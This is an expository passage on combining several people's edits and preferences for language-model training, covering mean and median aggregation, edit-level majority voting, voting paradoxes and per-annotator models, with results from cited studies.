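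Averaging numbers can also give a minority less than its share. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines a proposal for self-driving cars that describes each person's moral preferences as a list of numbers and averages the lists. Each list can be drawn as an arrow, and only the direction of the average arrow affects the car's decisions. Suppose a minority of 30% disagrees with the majority, and all arrows have the same length. By the paper's formula, the minority gets its way less often as the angle between the two groups' arrows grows, from about 26% of disputes at a right angle to only 13% at 150 degrees.

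### Averaging the weights of separate models

A fourth method trains several models and averages their weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, started from one pre-trained model and trained a separate copy for each of several reward models. If θ_i is the list of weights of copy *i*, the combined model has the weights

$$\theta=\sum_i\lambda_i\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

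A developer can choose the shares λ after training. Giving one reward more influence only requires mixing the existing copies again, whereas averaging the rewards before training would require a new training run for each choice of λ.

It is surprising that this works, since a network's output isn't a simple function of its weights. Rame and colleagues rely on two hypotheses. The first is that the mixed model does at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the separate copies' scores. The second is that no model trained in the same way could do better than the mixed model on one reward without doing worse on another. Both are more plausible if the copies start from the same pre-trained model, which keeps their weights close together. The first fails for networks trained from scratch.

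The results mostly supported the method. With two reward models for summaries, Rame and colleagues compared the range of trade-offs from mixing weights with the range from training on mixed rewards. They measured how far each range fell short of an ideal point, so lower figures are better. Mixing weights, which takes less compute, did slightly worse on news articles (0.367 against 0.340) and slightly better on Reddit posts (1.176 against 1.186). An equal mix of four copies also gave a reasonable compromise for a conversational assistant.

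These experiments combined automatic scores for qualities such as completeness and factual accuracy. They didn't combine models of people who had edited the same text, and averaging such models could lose the information about which edits go together. Imagine five tiny models, one per leaflet editor, with three weights each. Each weight is the log-odds of making one edit, and each model is 90% sure of what its editor did at each place. Three models have a weight of 2.20 for edit A and two have −2.20, so the average is 0.44, which corresponds to a probability of 61%. The same holds for B and C. The averaged model decides each place independently, so it makes all three edits (111) only 22% of the time, and about half the time it writes a text that no editor wrote. Large networks are far more complicated, so the example shows only a possible failure.

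A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the five models and choosing one at random for each request. Wojtowicz and colleagues call this a naive way to carry out a random draw, and it requires a separate model for each person.

### Exaggerated edits

Suppose the editor who wants 180 words learns that the developer will use the mean. That editor can ask for 680 words instead, which raises the mean from 80 to 180. The median stays at 60 either way.

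The other editors can exaggerate too. Suppose the developer accepts only lengths from 0 to 200 words. The reports settle when no editor can bring the mean closer to the length they want by changing only their own report. Here, the first three editors end up asking for 0, the fourth for 150 and the fifth for 200. The mean is 70, which is what the fourth editor wants, but none of the five reports the length they want. This fits a general result that Puppe and Rollmann (2021) describe in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*. When everyone wants something different, at most one person reports anything other than an extreme.

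The median removes the reason to exaggerate. If the median is 60 words, someone who wants 40 can move it only by asking for more than 60, and someone who wants 180 can move it only by asking for fewer than 60. Either change moves the leaflet's length further from what that person wants. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1980 that honesty is always a best strategy under this rule if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that each person has one favourite value and likes other values less the further they lie from it on either side.

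Moulin also showed that the rule keeps this property if we add fixed votes to the real ones. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes a version with evenly spaced fixed votes that comes close to the mean. With a range of 0 to 200 words, the fixed votes would be 40, 80, 120 and 160. The median of these four numbers and the five honest wishes is 70. The mean of the exaggerated reports was also 70, but under this rule everyone can report honestly.

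Trimming, which drops the highest and lowest reports and averages the rest, is a popular compromise. The trimmed mean of the honest lengths is 60, and a report of 680 doesn't change that. But the editor who wants 70 can get it by reporting 100, because the mean of 50, 60 and 100 is 70. Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023), in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, found in theory and in experiments that people keep exaggerating unless the trimming is extreme.

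Evidence from real judges is a little more favourable. *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) analyses 29,383 scores from halfpipe skiing, which switched from a plain mean to a trimmed one in the 2018/19 season. Under the plain mean, judges gave skiers from their own country 0.365 points more, on a 100-point scale, than the other judges gave the same run. Under the trimmed mean, the difference was 0.125 points, which could be chance. However, the drop was not statistically significant in the full sample. Panels also grew from five judges to six or more when the rule changed. Krumer and colleagues calculate that going from five to six could explain at most a 20% reduction, compared with the 66% they observed.

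Medians become harder to use when several quantities depend on one another. Suppose a leaflet has a limit of 100 words for three topics, and each of three editors wants to split the space equally between a different pair of topics. The median for every topic is then 50 words, for a total of 150. In a laboratory experiment by Puppe and Rollmann, groups of five divided a budget among three projects, and the medians were scaled to fit the budget. People were honest more often than under the mean, though less often than theory might suggest, and the groups' total welfare was higher. Under the mean, people mostly went to extremes when the best strategy was easy to spot.

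Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the same conflict affects language-model training. They study methods that estimate each annotator's preferences separately and then combine them. In their example, one annotator pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, which can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group. They also prove that, with *k* annotators, any method that gives nobody a reason to misreport can end up with as little as 1/*k* of the best possible welfare.

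Their proposed remedy takes the median of the annotators' estimated preferences for each feature, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Annotators then have almost no reason to misreport their preferences, and the results approach the best possible as the numbers of annotators and examples grow. But the proof assumes that the model can adjust each feature independently. The assumption fails under a word limit, because more detail on one topic leaves less room for the others.

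Another drawback of the median is that it ignores accuracy. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, consider workers who report how likely an answer is to be right, for example about traffic on a road. Workers may exaggerate to gain influence. The median gives them no reason to exaggerate, but it never gives more weight to the more accurate workers, so its total shortfall compared with the best worker can keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. Hao and Duan instead use a weighted mean and adjust the weights once the truth is known. They prove that workers then report honestly and that the shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. The method needs a later check, such as data from road sensors, so it doesn't help with matters of taste. Ignoring accuracy matters less there, because no editor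 is the most accurate.

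## The view that the edits most people made should stand

Pooled training copies the editors' mistakes, and counting votes on each edit avoids most of them. An edit that enough editors made is a majority edit, and applying all the majority edits to the draft gives the composite. If only one of five editors makes a misspelling, the composite leaves it out but can still include that editor's better changes.

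This view is easy for a developer to apply because nobody has to estimate how reliable each editor is, and the editors don't have to agree on a whole text. The developer can also justify every change by pointing to the people who made it.

### Counting the votes

Omelianchuk, Liubonko and colleagues (2024), in *Pillars of Grammatical Error Correction*, describe a procedure for combining the outputs of several grammar-correction programs. With human editors in place of the programs, it works like this:

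1. Line up each edited text with the draft, using as few insertions, deletions and replacements as possible.
2. Turn the differences into a list of edits, each with a place in the draft and a new wording.
3. Count how many editors made each distinct edit.
4. Discard every edit with fewer votes than the threshold.
5. Apply the remaining edits to the draft, starting with the one that has the most votes. Skip any edit that overlaps with one already applied.

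Let *E_j* be the set of edits that editor *j* made, and let τ be the threshold. With *n* editors, the set *A* of accepted edits is

$$A=\{e:\mathrm{count}(e)\ge\tau\},\qquad \mathrm{count}(e)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[e\in E_j]$$

where **1**[…] is 1 if editor *j* made the edit and 0 otherwise. In the leaflet, more than half of five editors means a threshold of three. Edits A, B and C have three votes each and don't overlap, so the composite is 111. This is also the median text.

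Two edits count as the same only if they put the same words in the same place. If two of five editors add "with food" and two others add "with a meal", neither edit has a majority, although four of the five wanted the advice. The overlap rule matters only when the threshold is lower than a majority. An editor can make at most one of two overlapping edits, so the two edits can't both have more than half the votes.

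The best threshold depends partly on why editors leave passages alone. If five editors work independently, and each makes half of the edits a text needs and 2% of those it doesn't need, a needed edit has only a 50% chance of getting three votes and entering the composite. Lowering the threshold to two votes raises this to 81%, while an unneeded edit has only a 0.4% chance of getting in. So a majority rule can be much too strict if editors often miss things. The calculation doesn't help with matters of taste, where no edit is needed or unneeded.

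### From speech recognition to grammar correction

Edit voting resembles ROVER, an older method of voting word by word that did well on Pavlichenko and colleagues' transcripts. Fiscus introduced ROVER in *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates* to combine the outputs of speech recognisers. Two of the best systems in a 1997 evaluation had almost the same error rate but made different mistakes. Of the 5,919 stretches of speech with errors, there were almost 1,500 where only one of the two systems made an error.

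ROVER lines up the first two transcripts, lines up the third with the result, and so on. It then chooses the most frequent word at each position, with "no word" as one of the options. Combining five recognisers this way gave a word error rate of 39.7%, compared with 44.9% for the best single system.

Fiscus reports two weaknesses that also apply to edits. The order in which ROVER adds the transcripts can affect the alignment, and votes often tie. In a test with three recognisers, ties occurred for 5,320 of about 30,000 words, and ROVER broke them arbitrarily. Adding the recognisers' confidence scores removed the ties and cut the error rate from 43.5% to 40.4%, but people who correct a draft seldom record how sure they are of each change.

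Alignment can still go wrong in newer systems. *MOVER* (Kamo, Ochiai and colleagues, 2025) extended ROVER to meetings with several speakers and combined nine systems. The simplest version had an error rate of 11.29%, worse than the best single system's 10.81%. The rate fell to 9.89% after the researchers repaired conflicts between word order and timing and stopped the program from matching words spoken far apart.

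For grammar correction, Tarnavskyi, Chernodub and Omelianchuk (2022), in *Ensembling and Knowledge Distilling of Large Sequence Taggers for Grammatical Error Correction*, moved the vote from words to edits. This allowed them to combine models with different designs, since the vote uses only the finished corrections. They also varied the threshold. With four models, the results on a collection of essays were:

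| Votes needed | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.21 | 41.68 | 40.50 |
| 2 | 55.02 | 43.14 | 52.15 |
| 3 | 64.48 | 37.49 | 56.36 |
| 4 | 71.71 | 27.89 | 54.57 |

Precision rises with each extra vote required, while recall is highest at two votes and falls after that. Recall is lower when every edit is accepted, probably because competing edits interfere with each other. Tarnavskyi and colleagues warn that this threshold of one vote can produce incoherent text. The best threshold by F0.5 is three, but a developer who worries more about missed errors might prefer two.

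Omelianchuk and colleagues later combined seven systems by keeping the edits that at least four of them made. On a standard test of essays, this majority vote had an F0.5 of 81.4, while the best of the seven systems scored 74.4. A trained model that scored whole corrections, taking into account how many systems had produced each one, got 78.6 on the same test. On a second test, the trained model scored slightly higher than the vote, 72.1 to 71.8.

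### Eight samples from one model

Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026), in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, applied the vote to a single language model. Language models tend to rewrite sentences that were already correct. Goto and colleagues expected that if a model corrected the same sentence several times, necessary corrections would recur and stylistic rewrites would vary. They had the model correct each sentence eight times, counted how often each edit appeared, and used separate development data to choose the vote threshold for each collection of texts.

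They compared the vote with two alternatives. One was the model's ordinary output, which takes the most probable word at each step. The other was minimum Bayes risk selection, which returns one of the eight corrections unchanged:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_8\}}\ \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}u(y,y_i)$$

Here *u* measures how well *y* would score if *y_i* were the right answer. The method therefore picks the most central correction, much like the methods that choose the most central crowd transcript. The table gives F0.5 for three models not specially trained for grammar correction. CWEB-G is website text with few errors, while JFLEG also rewards changes that make a sentence more fluent.

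| Collection and model | Ordinary output | Selection | Edit vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWEB-G, Gemma 2 9B | 33.0 | 33.1 | 42.7 |
| CWEB-G, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.9 | 22.8 | 36.9 |
| CWEB-G, Qwen3 8B | 38.5 | 39.1 | 42.9 |
| JFLEG, Gemma 2 9B | 70.8 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
| JFLEG, Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.4 |
| JFLEG, Qwen3 8B | 72.5 | 72.5 | 70.6 |

On CWEB-G, the best threshold for all three models was eight out of eight. Llama's precision rose from 19.8 to 37.9, but its recall fell from 61.5 to 33.1, so the higher score came from making far fewer changes. In one example, a learner wrote "when the semester start, students can not get away from the sunshine". With a threshold of two, the vote kept unnecessary changes such as "traveling" for "travelling" later in the sentence. With a threshold of seven, it kept only "starts" and left "get away from", which the human corrector had changed to "get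 over".

On JFLEG, F0.5 fell for two of the three models. This may be partly because Goto and colleagues chose the JFLEG thresholds to maximise a different score, based on overlapping word sequences, which rose for all three. Still, results in other languages suggest that the vote works best on texts that need few changes. It helped all three models on Ukrainian and Hindi texts that needed about one word change per sentence, and hurt all three on German texts that needed almost three. Czech was an exception, as the vote helped even though the texts needed more than two changes per sentence.

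These votes came from speech recognisers, grammar-correction systems, or repeated outputs of one model, not from people. Eight samples from one model resemble one editor doing the same job eight times. An edit that appears in all eight shows that the model is consistent, but it may be a mistake the model always makes. People bring different knowledge to a text, as the pharmacist does with advice about food, and they may phrase the same point differently. Pavlichenko and colleagues did combine transcripts from people, but those people were all trying to write down the same words.

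### Assembling a text or choosing one

Goto and colleagues explain that selection did worse than voting on CWEB-G because it has to return one of the eight corrections, even if all of them contain some unnecessary change. A vote can leave out every change that appears in only a few of them.

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Minimum Bayes' Risk Decoding for System Combination of Grammatical Error Correction Systems*, compared the two methods on the outputs of three systems. Keeping the edits that at least two systems made gave F0.5 scores of 60.58, 71.82 and 52.73 on three collections. Selection with F0.5 as the similarity measure gave 59.71, 69.95 and 52.05.

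They then combined the methods by adding the composites for thresholds of one, two and three to the candidates for selection. With precision as the measure of similarity, this raised the scores on the second and third collections to 73.42 and 53.51, higher than any single threshold achieved. The score on the first collection was 60.24, slightly below that of the two-vote composite. So a developer can select from a pool that contains both composites and the editors' own texts.

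Omelianchuk and colleagues estimated how well each approach could score if someone already knew the right answers. On one collection, the best combination of edits from their seven systems would have scored 87.4, while choosing the best whole output for each sentence would have scored 74.7. On another, the scores were closer, at 87.2 and 84.2. A composite can therefore be much better than any of the texts it draws on. However, the researchers point out that choosing a whole output keeps its internal coherence, which a composite can lose.

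### Edits that depend on one another

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, give the example "This is especially to people who are overseas." One person corrected this to "true for people" and another to "relevant to people". Suppose two more editors write "true of people" and "important to people":

| Editor | Added word | Preposition |
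|---|---|---|
| First | true | for |
| Second | relevant | to |
| Third (invented) | true | of |
| Fourth (invented) | important | to |
| Most frequent | true | to |

All four corrections are good English, but voting on each word separately produces "This is especially true to people who are overseas", an incorrect sentence that no editor wrote. Requiring more than half the votes for each change gives back the faulty draft that all four editors repaired, because "true" has only two votes out of four and no new preposition has more than one.

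ROVER can fail this way because it decides each position without using the surrounding words, as Fiscus acknowledges. Abida and Karray (2011), in *ROVER enhancement with automatic error detection*, added a step that uses context to find and remove words that are probably wrong, and error rates fell. In the example, though, removing "true" would bring back the original mistake, so a better check would have to restore one editor's whole phrase.

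Moving a sentence causes a similar problem, because the procedure records the move as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another. Suppose three of five editors move a warning, each to a different paragraph. The deletion gets three votes but each insertion gets only one, so the composite has no warning, although none of the five editors wanted to remove it.

Dependence can defeat a strict majority even when every place has only two options. Imagine that a draft leaflet lists one tablet in the morning, one in the evening and a daily total of two:

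| Editor | Morning | Evening | Daily total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Third (no changes) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The composite is inconsistent even though each editor's version is consistent. This couldn't happen with two linked places, because any two majorities of the editors share at least one member, and that editor's text contains both decisions. With three linked places, there may be no editor who belongs to all three majorities.

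List and Pettit (2004), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss this problem as the "discursive dilemma", in which majority votes on connected propositions can produce inconsistent conclusions even if every voter is consistent. The dilemma first drew attention in discussions of how courts with several judges reach decisions. List and Pettit (2002) had already proved that no procedure can guarantee consistent conclusions while also meeting some undemanding conditions, which include treating all voters alike and deciding every proposition by the same rule from the votes on that proposition alone. So no edit-by-edit rule that meets these conditions can always avoid the problem.

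One reply is to vote on larger chunks. If the developer treats the three tablet numbers as one chunk, the winning version will be one an editor wrote, so its numbers will add up. But the three editors then each vote for a different version, and none has a majority. The same happens with "true for", "relevant to", "true of" and "important to". Larger chunks keep the text coherent but split the vote, and the splitting gets worse as chunks grow, because a long passage usually has many good wordings. If the chunk is the whole leaflet, 111 wins with two votes out of five.

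The sensible compromise is to group only the edits that depend on one another and vote separately on the rest, but someone has to work out which edits are dependent. Jeong and colleagues' "atomic edit", the smallest change with a single intent, would keep a changed dose and its new total together. However, identifying atomic edits again requires guessing the editor's intent.

Raising the threshold doesn't reliably prevent errors when edits depend on each other. The first two editors of the tablet leaflet disagree about the morning and evening doses but agree on a total of three. If only their edits count and the rule requires unanimity, the composite again lists one tablet in the morning, one in the evening and a total of three.

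### When most editors are closer to the draft

Even though the edits in the original leaflet don't depend on one another, three of the five editors are closer to the untouched draft than to the composite. Editors 1, 2 and 3 are each one edit away from the draft and two away from the composite, 111.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described this possibility in 1976. Even when a majority decides every issue, most voters can be on the losing side of most issues. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer illustrate this in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* with five voters and three issues, in the same pattern as the leaflet. If each voter supports whichever proposal matches more of their views, the combined outcome of the three separate votes loses to its exact opposite by three votes to two.

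*The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) describes a related paradox, in which the combination that wins issue by issue can be the one that the fewest people voted for. In an example with 13 voters and three offices, the winner is the only one of the eight possible combinations that nobody chose. The paper also reports a real case from 1990, when none of 1.8 million voters in Los Angeles county was on the winning side of all 28 propositions. With edits, the smallest example is the earlier case of three editors who submit 110, 101 and 011, because the composite is 111, which none of them submitted.

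The second paradox seems less worrying for training. Brams and colleagues stress that a combination with no votes is merely nobody's first choice, and most voters might still prefer it to the alternatives. They also prove that the issue-by-issue winner agrees most with the voters in total, counting one point for each match and minus one for each mismatch. If the edits are independent, it hardly matters that no editor made all of them. When a long document has dozens of edits, the composite will nearly always differ from every editor's text.

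Anscombe's paradox is harder to dismiss, because it compares the composite with leaving the draft unchanged. Three editors are slightly worse off with the composite and two are much better off, so more editors favour the draft even though the composite needs fewer edits on average.

Both counts assume that every edit matters equally and that leaving a passage alone means approving it. If editor 1 thinks that "safe for most adults" matters three times as much as either of the other edits, editor 1 is closer to the composite, which then wins by three votes to two. If editors 1, 2 and 3 would accept one another's edits, there is no paradox.

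Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, showed that the paradox can't occur if the winning sides contain, on average, at least three quarters of the voters. The paradox requires more than half of the voters to lose on more than half of the issues. More than a quarter of all the individual votes are then on the losing side, so the average majority is below three quarters. In the leaflet, each winning side has only 60%. Wagner (1984), in *Avoiding Anscombe's paradox*, extended the rule to other limits. For example, an average majority of 90% guarantees that no more than a fifth of voters disagree with more than half of the decisions.

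A developer who accepts only edits with at least three quarters of the votes can therefore be sure that most editors won't be closer to the draft than to the composite. But this rule would reject every edit to the leaflet, because none has four votes out of five. The training target would then be the unchanged draft, even though all five editors had changed it.

The developer could instead keep the ordinary threshold and hold a final vote between the composite and the draft, which requires only one comparison. Checking the composite against every other combination of edits is much harder, and Baharav and colleagues prove that no efficient method is likely to exist for long lists of issues. They find this somewhat reassuring, because anyone who wanted to overturn the composite would also struggle to find a combination that beats it.

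If the leaflet's editors vote by counting edits, the draft beats the full composite by three to two, and the developer needs a fallback. Dropping edit C gives 110, which beats the draft by two votes to one, with editors 1 and 2 indifferent. But 101 and 011 do equally well, so the choice among the three is arbitrary. The full composite beats 110 by three to two, completing a cycle in which every text loses to another.

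However, the editors might not vote the way a count of their edits suggests. In a final vote, editors 1, 2 and 3 would see changes they hadn't made and say whether they accept them. The votes on single edits counted not making a change as a vote against it.

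## The view that each editor should have a separate model

A majority vote on the leaflet's edits produces a text that is further from three of the five editors' own versions than the draft was. If each editor instead gets leaflets written to their own taste, editor 2 gets advice about food and editor 3 gets advice to see a doctor first, and neither editor's preferences affect the other's leaflet. This requires a per-editor model, which is a model, or part of one, that predicts what one particular person would write or prefer.

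The argument for giving each editor a separate model is that people often differ in stable ways, and merging their answers destroys that information. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, argue that annotators may disagree systematically because of their biases and values, especially on subjective matters such as hate speech. If one pharmacist always adds food advice to leaflets and four colleagues never do, a majority vote removes every addition. Training one model on all five pharmacists' edits keeps the advice in some leaflets, but loses the information that one of them always wants it.

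Separate models also remove most of editors' reason to exaggerate. An editor who wants 180-word leaflets but asks for 680 words will get leaflets that are too long.

Some differences between people aren't stable, though. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) separate systematic variation, which a model can learn, from random variation, which it can't. As evidence of systematic variation, they cite a finding that community insiders label gang-related language differently from academic annotators. They also cite evidence that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so some of what looks like one person's view is noise.

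### Sharing most of the model

One person rarely supplies enough data to train a whole model, so most methods share nearly everything between people. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues use one network with a separate output for each annotator. The shared part *f* turns text *x_i* into a list of numbers, *h_i* = *f*(*x_i*), and annotator *j*'s output *p_j* predicts that person's label from *h_i*. Training minimises the total error over all the labels that people actually gave:

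$$\min\ \sum_i\sum_{j\in A_i}\ell\bigl(y_{ij},\,p_j(\cdot\mid h_i)\bigr)$$

Here *A_i* is the set of people who labelled item *i*, *y_ij* is the label from person *j*, and ℓ measures the error. Everyone's labels train *f*, but only person *j*'s labels train *p_j*. With leaflets, the shared part could use all the editors' work to learn to recognise when food advice is missing, and editor 2's output would only have to learn that editor 2 objects when it is. The method also estimates how uncertain a prediction is, and these estimates matched the annotators' disagreements better than those of traditional methods.

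Giving each person a separate output becomes unwieldy with thousands of people. Later systems instead store a short list of numbers for each person and feed it, along with the text, into one shared output. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one model per group. The group models outperformed both majority voting and one model per annotator, and used fewer resources than one model per annotator. When several people think alike, a model for the group may therefore work better than a model for each person.

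Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply the idea of sharing to reward models, which score a language model's outputs. They assume that people differ only in how much weight they give to a few shared components *R*₁ to *R_B*:

$$r_i(x,y)=w_{i1}R_1(x,y)+\dots+w_{iB}R_B(x,y),\qquad w_{ib}\ge 0,\quad \sum_b w_{ib}=1$$

Person *i* then prefers *y* to *y′* with probability σ(*r_i*(*x*, *y*) − *r_i*(*x*, *y′*)). Bose and colleagues first fit the components and the weights together on existing users' choices. For a new user, they keep the components fixed and fit only the weights, which takes far fewer choices.

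Suppose one component rewards full information and another rewards brevity. The leaflet 111 scores 3 and 0 on them, and the draft 000 scores 0 and 3. An editor with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives the two texts rewards of 2.4 and 0.6, and prefers 111 with 86% probability. An editor with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives them rewards of 0.9 and 2.1, and prefers the draft with 77% probability. Real components are learned in training and may not have such clear meanings.

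Variational preference learning, a method by Poddar and colleagues that Bose and colleagues used for comparison, doesn't fit weights for each new person. Instead, a network called an encoder turns a few of the person's choices into a hidden description, which is a list of numbers. The reward model takes that list as an extra input when it scores each text. Noise in the list during training is meant to help the reward model give sensible scores for people who weren't in the training data.

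The table shows the percentage of new users' choices that each of three methods predicted correctly. The simulated users had very different tastes and supplied nine choices each. The Reddit users were 20 paid workers who compared summaries and supplied 50 choices each. PRISM is a collection of conversations with people from 75 countries, and its 643 new users supplied fewer than four choices each on average.

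| Data | One reward for everyone | Hidden description | Shared components (LoRe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 86.4 | 86.5 | 93.3 |
| Reddit summaries | 64.3 | 62.7 | 66.7 |
| PRISM | 61.0 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The gain on Reddit is small, perhaps because the workers were all doing the same paid job. The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprisingly large for so few choices per person, and it needs to be replicated. The hidden descriptions did slightly worse than a single reward on both sets of real users, and Bose and colleagues found that they barely changed as users supplied more choices. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, calls the evidence for personal models mixed, since some studies found that models without personalisation did as well or better.

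### Describing an editor's taste in words

These methods learn from labels or choices. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, learn from edits, and the result is a written description such as "bullet points, brief". They leave the language model itself unchanged, because retraining it for millions of users would be expensive and could undo the safety testing it had passed. They call the general framework PRELUDE and their algorithm CIPHER. For each new document, CIPHER works as follows:

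1. Find the most similar documents the user has dealt with before, and retrieve the descriptions stored with them.
2. Ask the language model to merge these descriptions into one.
3. Write a draft with the merged description in the prompt.
4. Compare the draft with the user's edited text. If the user changed little, store the merged description again. Otherwise, ask the language model for a description that explains the edits, and store that.

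The rule for small changes in step 4 treats a nearly unedited draft as approval of the description. Gao and colleagues included it because a language model that has to explain a lack of edits would conclude that the user has no preferences.

In the tests of CIPHER, GPT-4 played a user whose hidden preferences depended on where a document came from. The user wanted news summarised for young children in playful language, Wikipedia pages in bullet points, and film reviews as questions and answers. There were five sources for summaries and four for emails, and CIPHER wasn't told which one a document came from. GPT-4 first checked whether a draft already satisfied the preference and edited it only if it didn't; without this check, it edited every draft.

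The next table gives the total edit distance over 200 documents, in tokens (words or parts of words). The methods that retrieve past examples used the five most similar ones.

| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description for all documents | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
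| True preference given | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER cut the editing of summaries by just under a third. It cut the editing of emails by 68%, or by 73% with a different measure of similarity between documents. Using a single description of an editor's preferences led to more editing of summaries than no learning at all, because one person can want different things in different documents, and averaging those wishes fails much as averaging across people can. Any per-editor model could have the same problem.

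Even so, the simulated user edited CIPHER's summaries five times as much as it would have edited summaries based on the true preferences. CIPHER's description was closest to the right one of five preferences in only 48% of rounds, compared with 20% by chance. For research abstracts, the user wanted tweet-like summaries with emojis. By round 20 the description mentioned emojis, but it also mentioned bullet points, and it still did in round 193. A real editor could have read the description and deleted the mention of bullet points, but couldn't have done that with a list of numbers.

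The evidence from people is limited. Three people edited 20 texts, some from CIPHER and some from a system given the true preference. The total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER and 98 for the other system. But Gao and colleagues told these people which preference to apply, so the test didn't involve their own tastes. The experiments also didn't include several editors of the same draft. That case might be easier in one respect, because a system usually has a record of who made each edit, whereas CIPHER had to infer the kind of document.

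### Three forms of pluralism

A model can respect disagreement in more than one way. Taylor Sorensen and co-authors distinguished three, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026) use in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* to organise their survey. Overton pluralism means covering the range of views that people actually hold. Asked how to improve the leaflet, such a model would present all three edits and the reasons for them. Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective faithfully, so a model asked to write as editor 2 would produce 010. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as people in a chosen population do:

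$$P_{\mathrm{model}}(y\mid x,g)\approx P_{\mathrm{people}}(y\mid x,g)$$

where *g* is the population. For the leaflet, that means writing 111 in 40% of cases, which is what pooled training aims for.

Per-editor models are closest to steerable pluralism. They can also provide distributional pluralism if the system picks an editor at random for each request. But a model that provides distributional pluralism may not be steerable. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two equally large groups, one that chooses option A 80% of the time and one that chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups correctly predicts 50% overall but is badly wrong about each group. They also treat personalisation as a separate goal, since predicting one user well doesn't show that a system represents a population.

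### Predicting individual annotators

The Learning With Disagreements competition, known as LeWiDi, tested both abilities on the same data. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) describe its third edition in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*. In the soft-label task, systems predicted how a group of annotators would divide over an item. In the per-annotator task, they predicted each person's answer. Fifteen teams took part, using four datasets:

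- Sarcasm in 7,036 replies, on a scale from 1 to 6, with 872 annotators.
- Irony in 18,778 social media replies in nine languages, yes or no, with 506 annotators.
- Whether two questions mean the same, for 500 pairs, on a scale from −5 to 5, with four annotators.
- Whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 500 pairs, with four annotators.

The winning system, Opt-ICL, used a language model further trained on more than 40 datasets in which annotators often disagreed. Its prompts included as many of an annotator's past answers as would fit. The second-placed system, described in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), prompted a language model with ten of the annotator's past answers, without any further training. A third system, twinhter, used a much smaller model trained on pairs of texts and annotators. All scores below measure error,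 so lower is better, and they are comparable only within a row.

| Data and task | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Always the most frequent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, per annotator | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| Irony, per annotator | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.319 | 0.316 |
| Same meaning, per annotator | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference, per annotator | 0.270 | 0.228 | 0.124 | 0.345 |
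| Sarcasm, soft labels | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 |
| Irony, soft labels | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
| Same meaning, soft labels | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Inference, soft labels | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 |

The best evidence for separate models is that all three systems predicted each individual's labels, then added up the predictions to get the soft labels. Other methods also did well. One team tied for first on the irony soft labels without any information about the annotators, and another did the same on inference by measuring how much a language model's explanations for different answers conflicted.

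Results for individuals were uneven. On irony, the winning system was wrong 28.9% of the time, against 31.6% for a rule that always gives the most frequent answer, and no other team did significantly better than that rule. Leonardelli and colleagues suggest that the large number of annotators was to blame. That can't be the whole explanation, because the systems improved more on the sarcasm data, which had more annotators and only about 37 answers from each, compared with 186 in the irony data. Sarcasm was rated on a six-point scale, and differences in how people use that scale may be easier to learn than differences in their sense of irony.

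Annotators' past answers helped the language models most. The Opt-ICL team found that adding age, gender and other background information made almost no difference, but another team, using a smaller model, got better results by adding nationality and ethnicity. On the two datasets with four annotators, the systems also had the annotators' written explanations, which improved the systems' scores. Editors seldom explain their changes, so results with edits may be worse.

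Ignatev and colleagues report that their system copied one annotator's habit of giving 0 to most pairs of questions that didn't contradict each other, even unrelated pairs, which colleagues scored negatively. The system never predicted 0 for two other annotators who rarely used it. It also tended to predict full agreement on items that seem straightforward. One such item was the reply "How old are you?" to someone reminiscing online about old coins, which more than half of the annotators called ironic.

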